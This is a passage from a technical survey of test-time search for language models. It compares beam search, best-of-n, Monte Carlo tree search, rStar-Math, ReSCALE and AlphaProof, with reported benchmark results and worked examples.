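Later comparisons also find that no single method is always best. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best choice depends on the generator, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) tested newer models on competition mathematics and science questions. Taking the shortest answer worked best at low budgets, beam search at medium budgets and majority voting at high ones. Beam search can still help a small model a lot. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model with a process reward model to guide its search was about as accurate as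 a 32-billion-parameter model on three sets of math problems.

### How pruning loses the right answer

If a final filter picks the wrong answer, the right one is still in the pool, and a better filter could recover it. Pruning can discard a partial answer that would have led to the right one, so the right answer may never enter the pool.

Yu and colleagues measured this loss using only coverage, which is the accuracy a perfect judge would reach in choosing the final answer. They compared beam search with independent sampling at equal numbers of finished solutions, using two 7-billion-parameter generators on GSM8K and MATH. On GSM8K, beam search guided by a process reward model led by more than 20 percentage points with one finished solution. Independent sampling was ahead at 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, independent sampling overtook beam search guided by a value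 model at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

Comparing the methods by number of finished solutions favors beam search here, because the program generated eight candidates at each step and discarded seven. It therefore generated several times as much text per finished solution as independent sampling. If both methods had generated the same amount of text, independent sampling would have overtaken beam search earlier.

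To diagnose failed searches, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution several times and counted it as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failures, there were valid partial solutions at every stage, but at some stage the search kept none of them. In the remaining 11% to 23%, the generator failed to produce a valid next step.

These mistakes limit coverage because the surviving solutions share a history. In independent sampling, a bad second step ruins one attempt and leaves the others unaffected, whereas a single round of bad scores in beam search can eliminate every correct attempt. Coverage therefore doesn't follow the 1 − (1 − p)^n curve, and may stop rising even if every wrong solution is sampled independently.

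Value-guided search fell furthest behind independent sampling on the hardest problems, where a search was most needed. With 32 finished solutions, it trailed by 3.1 points on the easiest level of MATH and by 23.9 points on the hardest. The latter gap grew to 32.8 points when Yu and colleagues left the hardest level out of training. Valid partial solutions to hard problems are rare, so the scorer has to pick a few good ones out of many bad ones.

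Yu and colleagues relied less on the scorer by drawing the surviving candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always keeping the top ones. This made the search more likely to keep at least one valid partial solution, by more than 11 percentage points on problems from a difficulty level absent from training. On MATH, the setting closest to a purely random choice gave the largest improvement over strict ranking. These results measure survival at individual selection stages, and Yu and colleagues did not report how many more problems the full search would solve.

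Cinquin and colleagues measured final accuracy on 23 math benchmarks, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model and its matching process reward model, which also chose the answer to return. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%. Beam search that kept four partial solutions averaged 71.8% or 71.9%, depending on whether it ranked them by their latest score or their total so far. These differences were not statistically significant, but beam search generated considerably more text. At least one of the eight independent solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems, so always choosing a correct solution when there was one would have raised best-of-8 accuracy by about 7 points.

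They also tested a method that searched harder for the best-scoring next step by sampling possible steps until the expected gain in score no longer justified another sample. This should work well if the scores are accurate forecasts, but it averaged only 70.5% to 71.4%. Raising the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 in greedy search didn't help either.

The scores were less reliable early in a solution, when beam search depends on them most. The correlation between the score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-n can rank candidates by the late scores alone, while beam search must use the early scores to decide which partial answers to drop. The experiment covers only one generator and one reward model, and a scorer that predicts correctness better at early steps might reverse the result.

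### Noise and systematic error

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, offer a formula for how wide a beam should be. They consider n candidates of which one is correct. Its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ, and every score also contains random error with standard deviation σ. The highest of n − 1 such errors is typically about σ√(2 log(n − 1)), so the best-looking wrong candidate gets a bonus of that size. The correct candidate gets none on average, because it is only one draw. Its advantage Δ exceeds the bonus as long as n is below

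1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

This limit is about 8 candidates when Δ is twice σ and about 91 when Δ is three times σ, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search.

The experiments compared two scorers on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, with beam widths from 1 to 4. A width of k meant k² candidates at each step. With a process reward model, all three generators improved, and the weakest, a Mistral model, rose from 42.3% to 51.2%. The other scorer was the generator's own confidence in the text, which is close to the score that translation systems used. With this scorer, Mistral fell from 42.4% to 38.5% and Llama from 59.7% to 54.3%, while Qwen stayed flat. Many decisions were nearly ties. In one biology question, the search dropped the correct path because a wrong one scored 0.009 higher.

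Dalal and colleagues present these results as consistent with the formula, but they couldn't observe Δ and σ directly, so they didn't test its predicted widths. The formula also doesn't explain why accuracy would fall below that of a single sample. If the scoring errors are equally random for all candidates and the correct candidate scores higher on average, the correct candidate is more likely to come first than any one rival. Taking the top score is then better than choosing at random from the same pool, however large n is. The formula gives roughly the point at which some wrong candidate usually wins, which can happen while selection is still better than a random choice.

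Selection does worse than chance only when errors in the scores favor particular kinds of wrong answer, such as the repetitive steps that Snell and colleagues saw or the empty translation. More noise makes a search less efficient, but a systematic preference for bad answers makes it harmful, and a wider search finds more of those answers. Averaging repeated scores reduces the noise but not the systematic preference.

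### How often to check

If frequent checks use a lot of compute and cause bad pruning, an obvious remedy is to check less often. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, introduce a setting g for the number of steps between checks. A developer can move between ordinary beam search (g = 1) and best-of-n (g equal to the length of a whole solution) by changing g.

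Between checks, the program extends only the surviving partial solutions, and it branches again just before the next check. For a 24-step solution with four survivors and four branches from each, checking every step takes 16 × 24 = 384 scorer calls, while checking every third step takes 16 × 8 = 128. The program also discards fewer generated steps.

The best interval between checks depended on the generator. For a strong 7-billion-parameter math model, checking every third step reached about 88% accuracy on 500 MATH problems. Checking every step used about four times as much computation and reached about 87.5%. A weaker general-purpose model did best on MATH with a check at every step, presumably because it was more likely to go wrong between checks. With a large enough compute budget, using a large scorer occasionally also worked better than using a small one constantly.

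Part of the saving comes from skipping checks that gave the search very little information. More than half of the scores changed by less than 1% of the full range over two steps. Developers usually define a step by a line break, which may fall in the middle of an argument, where there is nothing new to assess.

### The Game of 24

A language model can also score its own partial answers, without a separately trained reward model. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao et al., 2023) tested this on the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers, using each once, by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

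Making 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13 takes three steps. Subtracting 9 from 13 leaves 4, 4 and 10, subtracting 4 from 10 leaves 4 and 6, and multiplying those gives 24. At each step, the program prompts the generator with the remaining numbers to get possible next operations. The same generator then rates each result as a "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" route to 24. The breadth-first version keeps the best few results at each step, so it is beam search with the generator as scorer.

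When only two numbers remain, it is easy to check whether they can make 24. The four operations on 8 and 10 give 18, 2, −2, 80, 0.8 or 1.25, so that branch fails. With three numbers left, the generator has to predict whether 24 is reachable. Starting with 4 + 9 = 13 leaves 10, 13 and 13, which look no worse than the solvable 4, 4 and 10, but no sequence of operations turns them into 24. If the generator rates several such dead ends above the solvable branches, the search loses the solution at the first step.

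The tests used 100 games that people find relatively hard. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023) reports that GPT-4 solved 4% of them when it wrote out its reasoning in a single attempt. Tree of Thoughts with a beam of five solved 74%. Much of this gain came from making more attempts, since at least one of 100 independent attempts was right in 49% of games. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the tree search examined about 70 positions per game with four model calls each, or about 280 calls, though each call was shorter than a full attempt.

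The game has at most 36 possible first steps, 18 second steps and 6 third steps. That makes at most 3,888 sequences, and an ordinary program can check them all in well under a second. The experiment tested whether a language model could propose and judge steps well enough to guide a search, in a setting where success is easy to verify.

The 4% figure is for GPT-4 in 2023. Current reasoning models can usually solve such a puzzle in one answer, because they try and reject combinations within a single chain of thought. The game now serves mostly to demonstrate search software. *Framework of Thoughts* (2026), for example, uses the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 to show how its program builds and runs a search tree.

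### Going back to an earlier branch

Tree of Thoughts also has a depth-first form, suited to problems with more steps. One test used five-by-five crosswords with ten clues. The program develops the most promising partial grid one word at a time, rather than advancing several grids together. If the grid's score falls below a threshold, the program erases the last word and tries the next candidate. *Tree of Uncertain Thoughts Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2023) adds a second threshold, which rejects a branch if the generator's ratings of it are too uncertain.

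Backtracking can repair a mistake that looked reasonable at first. If a wrong word fits the first clue and the conflict appears only four words later, a depth-first search can return and replace the word, but a beam search that has deleted the alternatives can't. Backtracking doesn't help when the scorer wrongly rejects a good branch, because the basic version never reopens a branch that falls below the threshold. It also doesn't help if a dead end continues to score well. The program can also spend a long time exploring branches that follow from one early mistake before it returns far enough to change it.

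Monte Carlo tree search, the next method in the ordering, keeps all its branches open and uses later results to decide which to revisit.

### When the sequence is a series of actions

Beam search needs only a model that continues sequences and a way to score them, so it isn't limited to text. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (2021), Janner and colleagues trained the kind of neural network behind language models on records of behavior. Each record, called a trajectory, lists in order the state of a system, the action taken, the reward received, the next state, and so on. By continuing a trajectory, the trained model both proposes actions and predicts how the system will respond.

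If beam search ranks these trajectories by probability, as in translation, it imitates behavior typical of the training data. Adding a desired final state to the model's input makes the search look for a likely route to that state. Janner and colleagues then replaced the log-probabilities with predicted rewards, without changing the search procedure. This made the method a planner, because it now chooses actions for their predicted rewards.

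To control a real system, the program carries out only the first action of the best trajectory, observes the new state and searches again. Engineers call this receding-horizon control.

Adding up rewards step by step can make the search shortsighted. Suppose one action earns 5 points now and nothing later, while another earns nothing now and 10 points on the next step. A beam of one that ranks by reward so far takes the 5 points and discards the better plan. Janner and colleagues therefore added estimates of the reward still to come, which *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the reward-to-go. The actions then score 5 and 10, and the search keeps the second. This estimate has the same role as the value model in mathematics.

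Whether a system is planning therefore can't be determined just from its use of beam search. A translation system uses beam search to find probable text without predicting the text's effects. Beam search over a mathematical solution falls between translation and planning, because its scorer predicts whether a line of reasoning will succeed but not how anything outside the text will respond.

Planning with a learned model adds another source of over-optimization. The search may find actions for which the model overestimates the reward, or a trajectory that depends on the system responding in a way it never would. Searching again after each action limits the second problem, because the observed state replaces the predicted one and errors don't build up over the whole plan. But the program can detect the error only after taking the first action, which it may not be able to undo.

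## Monte Carlo tree search over reasoning steps

Monte Carlo tree search became well known through programs that play Go and chess, where a node of the tree is a board position and a branch is a move. In a search over reasoning, a node is a partial solution and a branch adds one step to it.

### Four phases on a small tree

Suppose the problem is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that aren't divisible by 3. The generator has proposed two ways to start. Step A adds the numbers in order (1 + 2 + 4 + 5 and so on). Step B takes the total of all hundred numbers, 5,050, and sets out to subtract the multiples of 3. For every step in the tree, the program stores how often it has visited the step and the average result of those visits. One round of the search has four phases:

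1. **Selection.** Starting from the problem, the program picks a step by a fixed rule, then picks among the steps below it, until it reaches one with nothing below it. Here it picks B and then a step that counts 33 multiples of 3.
2. **Expansion.** The generator writes several possible next steps, and the program adds them to the tree. One gives the sum of the multiples as 1,683, and another wrongly gives 1,650.
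3. **Simulation.** The program estimates how a new step will turn out. It can have the generator finish the solution and then score the answer, or it can ask a value model for an immediate estimate. Finishing from 1,683 gives 5,050 − 1,683 = 3,367, which is correct and scores 1.
4. **Backup.** The program adds one visit to each step on the path back to the problem and includes the new result in each step's average.

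If B had four earlier visits with an average of 0.4, its new average is (4 × 0.4 + 1)/5 = 0.52. The correct sum was two levels below B, but finding it changes how B compares with A in the next round. The score of 1 assumes that the program has access to the right answer, as it does on training problems. On a new problem, it has to rely on a learned scorer.

A full pass through the four phases is often called a rollout. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that traditional versions of the search discard the steps they generate during simulation, while recent language-model versions keep them in the tree. Later rollouts can then continue from those steps.

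### Choosing the next step to explore

The selection rule has to divide a limited number of visits between steps that have done well and steps that the program has hardly tried. AlphaZero used a rule called PUCT, which picks the step with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

Q is the step's average result, P is the probability that the generator gave it, n is the number of visits to the step, and N is the number of visits to its parent. The developer sets the constant c, and a larger c means more exploration. Suppose c = 1.5 and the program has visited the problem 16 times:

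| Step | Q | P | n | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 12 | 1.5 × 0.3 × 4/13 = 0.14 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.5 × 0.5 × 4/5 = 0.60 | 1.00 |

The other 0.2 of the probability belongs to opening steps that the program didn't sample. The program tries B next, although A has the better average, because B has had few visits and the generator assigns it a high probability. If the next two results under B are both 0, B's total falls to 0.72, A's rises slightly to 0.75, and the program returns to A.

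A beam search that kept only one opening step would have discarded B as soon as A scored higher. Tree search can return to B after a dozen attempts under A, and if it finds a good result deep under B, it can direct more of its budget there. An early scoring error therefore does less harm than in beam search, provided enough budget remains to correct it.

Some language-model searches use an older rule, UCT, whose exploration bonus is c√(ln N / n). Because this bonus doesn't depend on the generator's probabilities and is infinite at n = 0, UCT tries every available step at least once. PUCT can leave an unlikely step untried for a long time. This saves computation when the generator's probabilities are a good guide, but delays the discovery of a correct step that has a low generator probability.

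Developers also choose how to combine results during backup. If four visits to a step return 0, 0, 0 and 1, their average is 0.25 and their maximum is 1. Wei and colleagues recommend the maximum for tasks such as coding, where tests give a clear pass or fail and one success is enough. They recommend the average for mathematics, where results vary more. With a noisy scorer, the maximum may only reflect the scorer's largest overestimate.

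### A language model that predicts the effects of its moves

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version of this search, called RAP (Reasoning via Planning). It used a language model as a world model, meaning a model that predicts how actions change a situation. One test was Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about moving blocks into specified stacks. A program listed the legal moves, and the language model LLaMA-33B predicted how the blocks would stand after each one. The search scored moves by the probability the language model gave them and by how many of the goal's conditions the predicted arrangement met.

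With 20 rollouts per puzzle, RAP solved all the two-move puzzles, 88% of the four-move puzzles and 42% of the six-move puzzles. When the same model wrote ten independent plans per puzzle, at least one was correct for 23%, 7% and 0% of the puzzles, respectively. GPT-4, writing one plan per puzzle, solved 50%, 63% and 40%.

One puzzle shows how backup helped. The goal included putting an orange block on a red one, but doing this first made another part of the goal impossible. A plain chain of thought started with that move and failed. RAP also started with it in its early rollouts, then explored other opening moves and found a plan that worked.

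The large gap between RAP and independent sampling can't be attributed to the tree alone, because RAP also had a list of legal moves and a score for progress toward the goal. The independent plans used neither. A program that sampled whole plans and used both might have closed some of the gap.

On GSM8K, a grade-school math benchmark, each action was a smaller question and each new state included its answer. With LLaMA-33B, a single chain of thought scored 29.4% and a vote among ten chains scored 46.8%. RAP scored 48.6% with ten rollouts, and 51.6% when the rollouts' answers were combined. Hao and colleagues compared ten rollouts with ten chains, but a rollout requires many more model calls because RAP generates several questions at each step and samples several answers to estimate confidence. With equal computation, RAP's lead of about two to five points might have been smaller or absent.

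In Blocksworld, RAP is closer to planning than most searches over mathematical text are, because it predicts the effects of moves and compares them with a goal. But it predicts changes only to a description of the blocks, and nothing outside the program checks those predictions during the search, so if the model mispredicts where a block ends up, RAP can return a plan that fails when someone carries it out.

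### rStar-Math

The strongest published case for tree search over mathematical reasoning came from *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft Research Asia. *rStar-Math* used generators with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, and ran the search both to produce training data and to answer test questions.

Each step consists of a short explanation and Python code for the calculation. The program runs the code together with the code from all earlier steps, and adds the step to the tree only if the code runs without an error. This check can't detect code that runs but calculates the wrong thing, such as code that subtracts the multiples of 4 instead of 3 in the earlier example.

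The training data covered 747,000 math problems with recorded answers. For most of the training, the program ran at least 16 rollouts per problem and considered eight candidates at each step. A correct final answer added 1 to the running total of every step on its path, and a wrong answer subtracted 1. Steps that often led to correct answers therefore had high averages.

Guan and colleagues considered these averages too noisy to use as exact grades, but accurate enough to separate good steps from bad ones. For each point in a solution, they therefore paired two high-scoring steps that led to a correct answer with two low-scoring steps that led to a wrong one, and trained the scorer to rate the good step in each pair higher. They call the result a process preference model.

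The cycle of search and training ran four times. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a 236-billion-parameter model, generated the solutions for the first round, and the project's own 7-billion-parameter generator took over from the second. The share of training problems solved rose from 60% to 90%. For olympiad-level problems, it rose from 21% to 81%, partly because the last round used many more rollouts on problems that remained unsolved.

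The results separate some of the effect of training from the effect of search:

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no search | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| After four rounds of training, no search | 78.4% | 26.7% |
| With search, 8 solutions (16 for AIME) | 89.4% | 50.0% |
| With search, 64 solutions | 90.0% | 53.3% |

On MATH, training added about 20 points and search added another 11. Increasing the number of solutions from 8 to 64 then added only 0.6 points. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 85.5% on MATH and 44.6% on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, and o1-mini scored 90.0% and 56.7%. Both were leading models in early 2025, but newer ones have long since outperformed them.

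The scorer seems to have limited final accuracy more than the generator did. With the same process preference model and 64 solutions, a 1.5-billion-parameter generator reached 88.6% on MATH, close to the 7-billion-parameter generator's 90.0%. At test time, the search also relied on the scorer's first estimate for most candidates, because it generated 32 candidates for each step but ran only four rollouts to update their values.

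Guan and colleagues also compared tree search with best-of-n, using the same generator. Tree search reached 89.4% on MATH and 50.0% on AIME, while best-of-n with a scorer for complete solutions reached 82.6% and 26.7%. The two methods also used different scorers, and the comparison matched the number of finished solutions rather than the number of tokens. On AIME, tree search generated an average of 15,693 tokens per solution, or about a million tokens for 64 solutions. Best-of-n could have drawn many more solutions with the same number of tokens.

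### Why DeepSeek abandoned tree search

Also in January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a much less favorable account of Monte Carlo tree search, which it had tried and abandoned while developing its reasoning model R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces the stages of R1's development, lists DeepSeek's reasons.

One problem was the size of the search space. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, but a language model chooses each token from tens of thousands, and a solution can run to thousands of tokens. DeepSeek limited the number of continuations from each node to keep the tree manageable. It found that this could trap the search in a local optimum, where it keeps improving a mediocre approach. If the program samples eight continuations and none contains the key idea, further rollouts from them are unlikely to help.

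DeepSeek also had trouble training a value model that could judge unfinished solutions. In AlphaZero, search finds better moves than the network alone, and the network improves by training on those moves. Without a reliable value model, search doesn't produce better solutions to train on, so the model doesn't keep improving. DeepSeek had similar objections to process reward models. It had difficulty defining a step in general reasoning and judging whether a step was correct, and it expected that the model being trained would learn to exploit the reward model's errors in large-scale training.

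rStar-Math did get such a cycle to work, at least for four rounds. Guan and colleagues tested the scorer from each round with the same generator, and accuracy on MATH rose from 75.2% to 87.0%. Their task was easier in several respects. They searched over whole steps instead of tokens, worked only on math problems with recorded answers, and began with solutions from a much larger model. DeepSeek wanted a method for reasoning in general. Its account gives a developer's reasons for dropping an early attempt and isn't a controlled comparison, so it can't show how much each difference mattered.

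Later work supports searching over units larger than single tokens. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses tree search during reinforcement learning and adds 256 tokens at each node, so a solution of 16,384 tokens takes 64 steps through the tree instead of 16,384. Of the four lengths tested, from 128 to 1,024 tokens, 256 gave the best balance. Longer steps made the tree narrower and the search less likely to find a correct solution.

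### When more rollouts lower accuracy

A larger budget can also make tree search worse. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, studied an AlphaZero-style search with Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023. They tested it on GSM8K and the Game of 24, with three ranges of token use per problem. They also tested ReSCALE, their own method, which uses the same generator and value network but divides the rollouts differently:

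| Task and budget | AlphaZero-style search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 500 to 2,000 tokens | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| GSM8K, 6,000 to 8,000 tokens | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| GSM8K, 16,000 to 18,000 tokens | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Game of 24, 200 to 2,000 tokens | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Game of 24, 2,000 to 4,000 tokens | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Game of 24, 4,000 to 6,000 tokens | 82.9% | 85.3% |

On GSM8K, the AlphaZero-style search with its largest budget did about as well as best-of-32, which scored 53.4% with roughly a fifth of the tokens. On the Game of 24, best-of-32 scored 54.1%, so the search remained far ahead even after its accuracy fell.

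Ugadiarov and colleagues examined trees that had led to wrong answers and found that the AlphaZero-style search had spent most of its visits on a few steps and left the others almost untested. Larger budgets made this imbalance worse. The search also tends to choose the most visited step at the end, so a step that looked good early could win mainly because it had been visited so often.

ReSCALE changes how the program chooses each next step of the answer. It first picks a varied set of candidates by adding random noise to each candidate's log probability and keeping the highest totals. Because the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to sampling candidates without replacement in proportion to their probabilities.

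It then runs a tournament called Sequential Halving. With eight candidates and 24 rollouts, for example, each round uses eight rollouts:

- In round one, all eight candidates get one rollout each, and the better half survive.
- In round two, the remaining four get two rollouts each, and two survive.
- In round three, the two finalists get four rollouts each, and the better one becomes the next step of the answer.

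Every candidate therefore gets at least one rollout, and the final choice is between two candidates with seven rollouts each. Like beam search, the tournament permanently eliminates candidates, but only after exploring the steps below them. It also gives the most rollouts to the candidates that are hardest to tell apart.

In a separate test on GSM8K with 50 rollouts, the full method scored 60.1%. Replacing Sequential Halving with PUCT lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7.

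The results show more clearly that ReSCALE prevents a decline than that it benefits from extra computation. From the middle to the largest budget on GSM8K, its average rose by only half a point, less than the variation between its settings, and its best single result fell from 60.2% to 59.7%. On the Game of 24, the differences between the two methods are also close to that variation. The experiments cover one small model, and the larger budgets changed the width and depth of the tree as well as the number of rollouts.

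The result still helps explain over-optimization, where more search lowers accuracy. Dividing the rollouts differently removed most of the decline without changing the value network, so exploitable errors in the network can't be the whole explanation. They probably contributed, since a step that the network overrates is likely to get too many visits. ReSCALE still relies heavily on the value network. In its tournament scores, a value advantage of 0.1 outweighs a ratio of more than 100 to 1 in the generator's probabilities. If the network consistently scores bad steps above good ones, Sequential Halving will still select the bad steps.

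Wei and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that tree search helps most when a program can reliably check the final answer, as in mathematics and coding. In those areas, they report typical gains of 10% to 40% over greedy search. For open-ended writing, they find only marginal gains over simpler but strong methods.

### Making tree search affordable

Each rollout depends on the results of earlier ones, so a basic tree search has to run them one at a time. Beam search can generate all its candidates for a step together, and best-of-n can generate whole answers in parallel. A service that uses tree search may therefore answer most questions quickly but take a long time on a few.

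Kim and colleagues tried to reduce these delays with early stopping and parallel rollouts. An existing technique stops the search as soon as a solution passes a chosen score. They added a second rule that stops searches that seem unlikely to succeed. Their scorer gives each step a number between 0 and 1, and a solution's score is the product of its step scores, so it can't rise as steps are added. If a partial solution has steps scored 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, its total is 0.27, and no continuation can bring it up to a threshold of 0.3. When every unfinished solution in the tree is below the threshold, the program can stop without missing a solution that would have passed.

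This strict condition stopped only about 5% of searches on 500 MATH problems. Kim and colleagues therefore relaxed it to ignore branches whose first step scored poorly, because such branches rarely recovered. The relaxed rule stops more searches, but it can occasionally end one that would have succeeded.

When several rollouts run at once, the program has to keep them from all following the same branch, so Kim and colleagues count each rollout as a visit as soon as it starts. In the PUCT example, B had the higher total, so eight rollouts launched together would all go to B if the counts stayed fixed. If each launch counts as a visit, B's exploration bonus shrinks each time, and the sixth rollout goes to A. A scheduler then assigns the computation saved by early stopping to other searches, prioritizing those that have waited longest or are close to the passing score.

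The tests used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The delay for the slowest 1% of requests reportedly fell by a factor of up to 2.83 compared with ordinary tree search. The reported average improvements imply a factor of about 1.6, while the existing early-stopping technique alone provided a factor of 1.38. In one of the four test settings, running rollouts in parallel reduced the number of requests handled to 0.8 times the number with early stopping alone, because most problems needed only a few rollouts.

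Accuracy on the 500 MATH problems fell by less than one percentage point with either model. Kim and colleagues say the system preserves accuracy, but on a second set of 40 competition problems, the Qwen model's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 65.0%. This three-problem difference could be chance, but the test is too small to rule out a real loss.

Even ordinary tree search scored higher than beam search with a beam of eight in these experiments. On the MATH problems, it scored 75.3% against 72.9% with Llama and 88.3% against 87.1% with Qwen, and it generated fewer tokens on average. The slowest requests took longest under beam search, despite its parallel generation, because it used so much computation that other requests had to queue.

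### Tree search in leading models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek's alternative to tree search. The company trained an early version of the model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, with rewards from simple rules such as whether a math answer was correct or a program passed its tests. As training progressed, the model wrote longer chains of thought, and its single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a vote among 16 independent answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. Both figures are well above rStar-Math's 53.3%, but the models differ too much in size and training for a fair comparison of the two methods.

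R1-Zero's scores therefore came from long chains of thought and parallel samples, without external tree search. DeepSeek also released its R1 models publicly, so others can run them without search software.

It is harder to tell how a closed service produces its answers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to models that run on infrastructure outsiders can't inspect. A slow answer might come from one long chain of thought, several parallel chains or a tree search, and the finished text doesn't reveal which. Unless a developer describes the software that runs its model, outsiders can't rule out a tree search.

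Tree search may also have been used to train a model that doesn't run it when answering. The rStar-Math generator, for example, learned from solutions that tree search had found, and then scored 78.4% on MATH without any search. So a developer that truthfully says its deployed model uses no outside search may still have used tree search to build it.

The experiments with RAP, rStar-Math, ReSCALE and parallel tree search all used open models that are small by current standards. They don't test how much tree search would improve a leading reasoning model, which already does some of this exploration in its chain of thought.

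## AlphaProof: tree search with an exact proof checker

Tree search over ordinary mathematical text has to rely on a learned scorer when a problem's answer isn't already known. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof runs a similar search in a formal language, where a program can check any finished proof exactly.

### Theorems, proof states and tactics

The formal language is Lean, in which people write mathematics as code. A user states a theorem and builds a proof by applying tactics, which are small programs that change what remains to be proved. The proof state lists the facts currently available and the goals still to be proved.

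Suppose the theorem is that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". One tactic moves "P and Q" into the list of known facts and leaves "Q and P" as the goal. Another splits that goal into two, Q and P, and the known fact proves each of them. Once no goals remain, a small part of Lean called the kernel checks the complete proof against the rules of logic, so a mistake in a tactic can't make Lean accept an invalid proof.

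Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", that closes any goal without proving it. Mathematicians use it to mark gaps in a draft, and a finished proof can't contain it.

### Searching when every subgoal must be proved

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof's search tree, in which each node is a proof state and each branch is a tactic. The generator is a network with 3 billion parameters and two outputs, a policy that proposes tactics and a value that estimates how many more tactics the proof needs. A state that needs ten more has a value of −10. The search converts this value to a score between 0 and 1, which starts at 1 for a state one step from the end and is multiplied by 0.99 for each additional step. A state ten steps from the end therefore scores 0.91, and one fifty steps away scores 0.61. The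 search then uses a version of the PUCT rule to choose where to look next.

At each new state, the program draws six tactics, runs them in Lean, discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same state. DeepSeek found that a search can get stuck when each state has a fixed set of continuations, so AlphaProof draws more tactics at states it visits often. With the settings Hubert and colleagues published, a state gets its second batch after about 2,150 visits and its third after about 6,800. In a search of 4,000 rollouts, only the opening state and perhaps a few after it would get a second batch.

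Most nodes require only one successful tactic, but when a tactic splits a goal, AlphaProof has to prove every part. It scores a split by its longest branch, which favors tactics that divide a problem evenly. Suppose one tactic leaves subgoals that need 3 and 20 more steps, and another leaves two that need 12 each. AlphaProof ranks the second higher because its longest branch is 12 steps rather than 20, even though its total is larger, at 24 steps against 23.

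Within a split, the search favors the unproved subgoal that looks hardest. This is sensible because proving the easy part is wasted effort if the hard part is impossible. The method requires subgoals that don't affect one another, but some do, a problem that *Nazrin* (2026) describes as "metavariable coupling". For example, a program trying to prove that there is a number greater than 3 and less than 5 could choose 10 to settle the first goal, making the second impossible.

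### Training by proving and disproving

The network first learned from code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 examples of tactics in Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-written proofs. Most of its ability came from reinforcement learning on problems that a version of Gemini had translated into Lean. Gemini produced some 80 million formal statements from about a million problems in ordinary language by translating each problem in many different ways.

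Many of these translations were wrong. On a test set of 50 olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right in one attempt. Wrong translations were still useful for training, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove a statement even if it misrepresents its source. A scheduler assigned one of these two tasks at random and favored problems that the system solved only some of the time. The network then trained on the successful proofs and disproofs, and the program discarded the failures.

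DeepSeek couldn't get this cycle of search and training to work for general reasoning, but Lean makes it easier. When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, AlphaProof counts how many steps remained at each earlier state and trains its value output on those counts. By the end of training, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past olympiad problems with 300 rollouts per problem, a level earlier versions couldn't reach even with far more search.

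The reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. Translating the problems took another 100,000.

### Learning from variants of one problem

If a long search fails, AlphaProof can train on the problem it is trying to solve. Gemini writes variants of the theorem, such as special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate results. Promising variants go back into the prompt to produce more, and after up to 15 rounds the program has hundreds of thousands of them. AlphaProof then repeats its training cycle on the variants and the original problem together. *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem* (Rute, 2024) relays examples of variants from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, such as proving a statement only for even numbers or only for numbers below some limit.

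AlphaProof needs the variants because it learns only from successes, and an unsolved problem provides none. It can learn from solving easier variants, and the tactics that solve them may also work on the original problem.

Rute argues that ordinary tree search wastes much of the information it finds. Two branches share only their opening steps, so if the search has trouble with a certain kind of subgoal in one branch, it will have the same trouble in another. With training, a success in one place can change the tactics the network proposes everywhere else.

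A search with a fixed generator can only choose among tactics that the generator proposes often enough to sample. If the key tactic has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a batch of six samples contains it about 0.06% of the time. If training on variants raises that probability to 5%, a batch contains it 26% of the time. After that training, the original distribution is a poor guide to what the search is likely to find.

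Hubert and colleagues tested both ways of spending more computation on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 189 from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition:

| Method and average budget per problem | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
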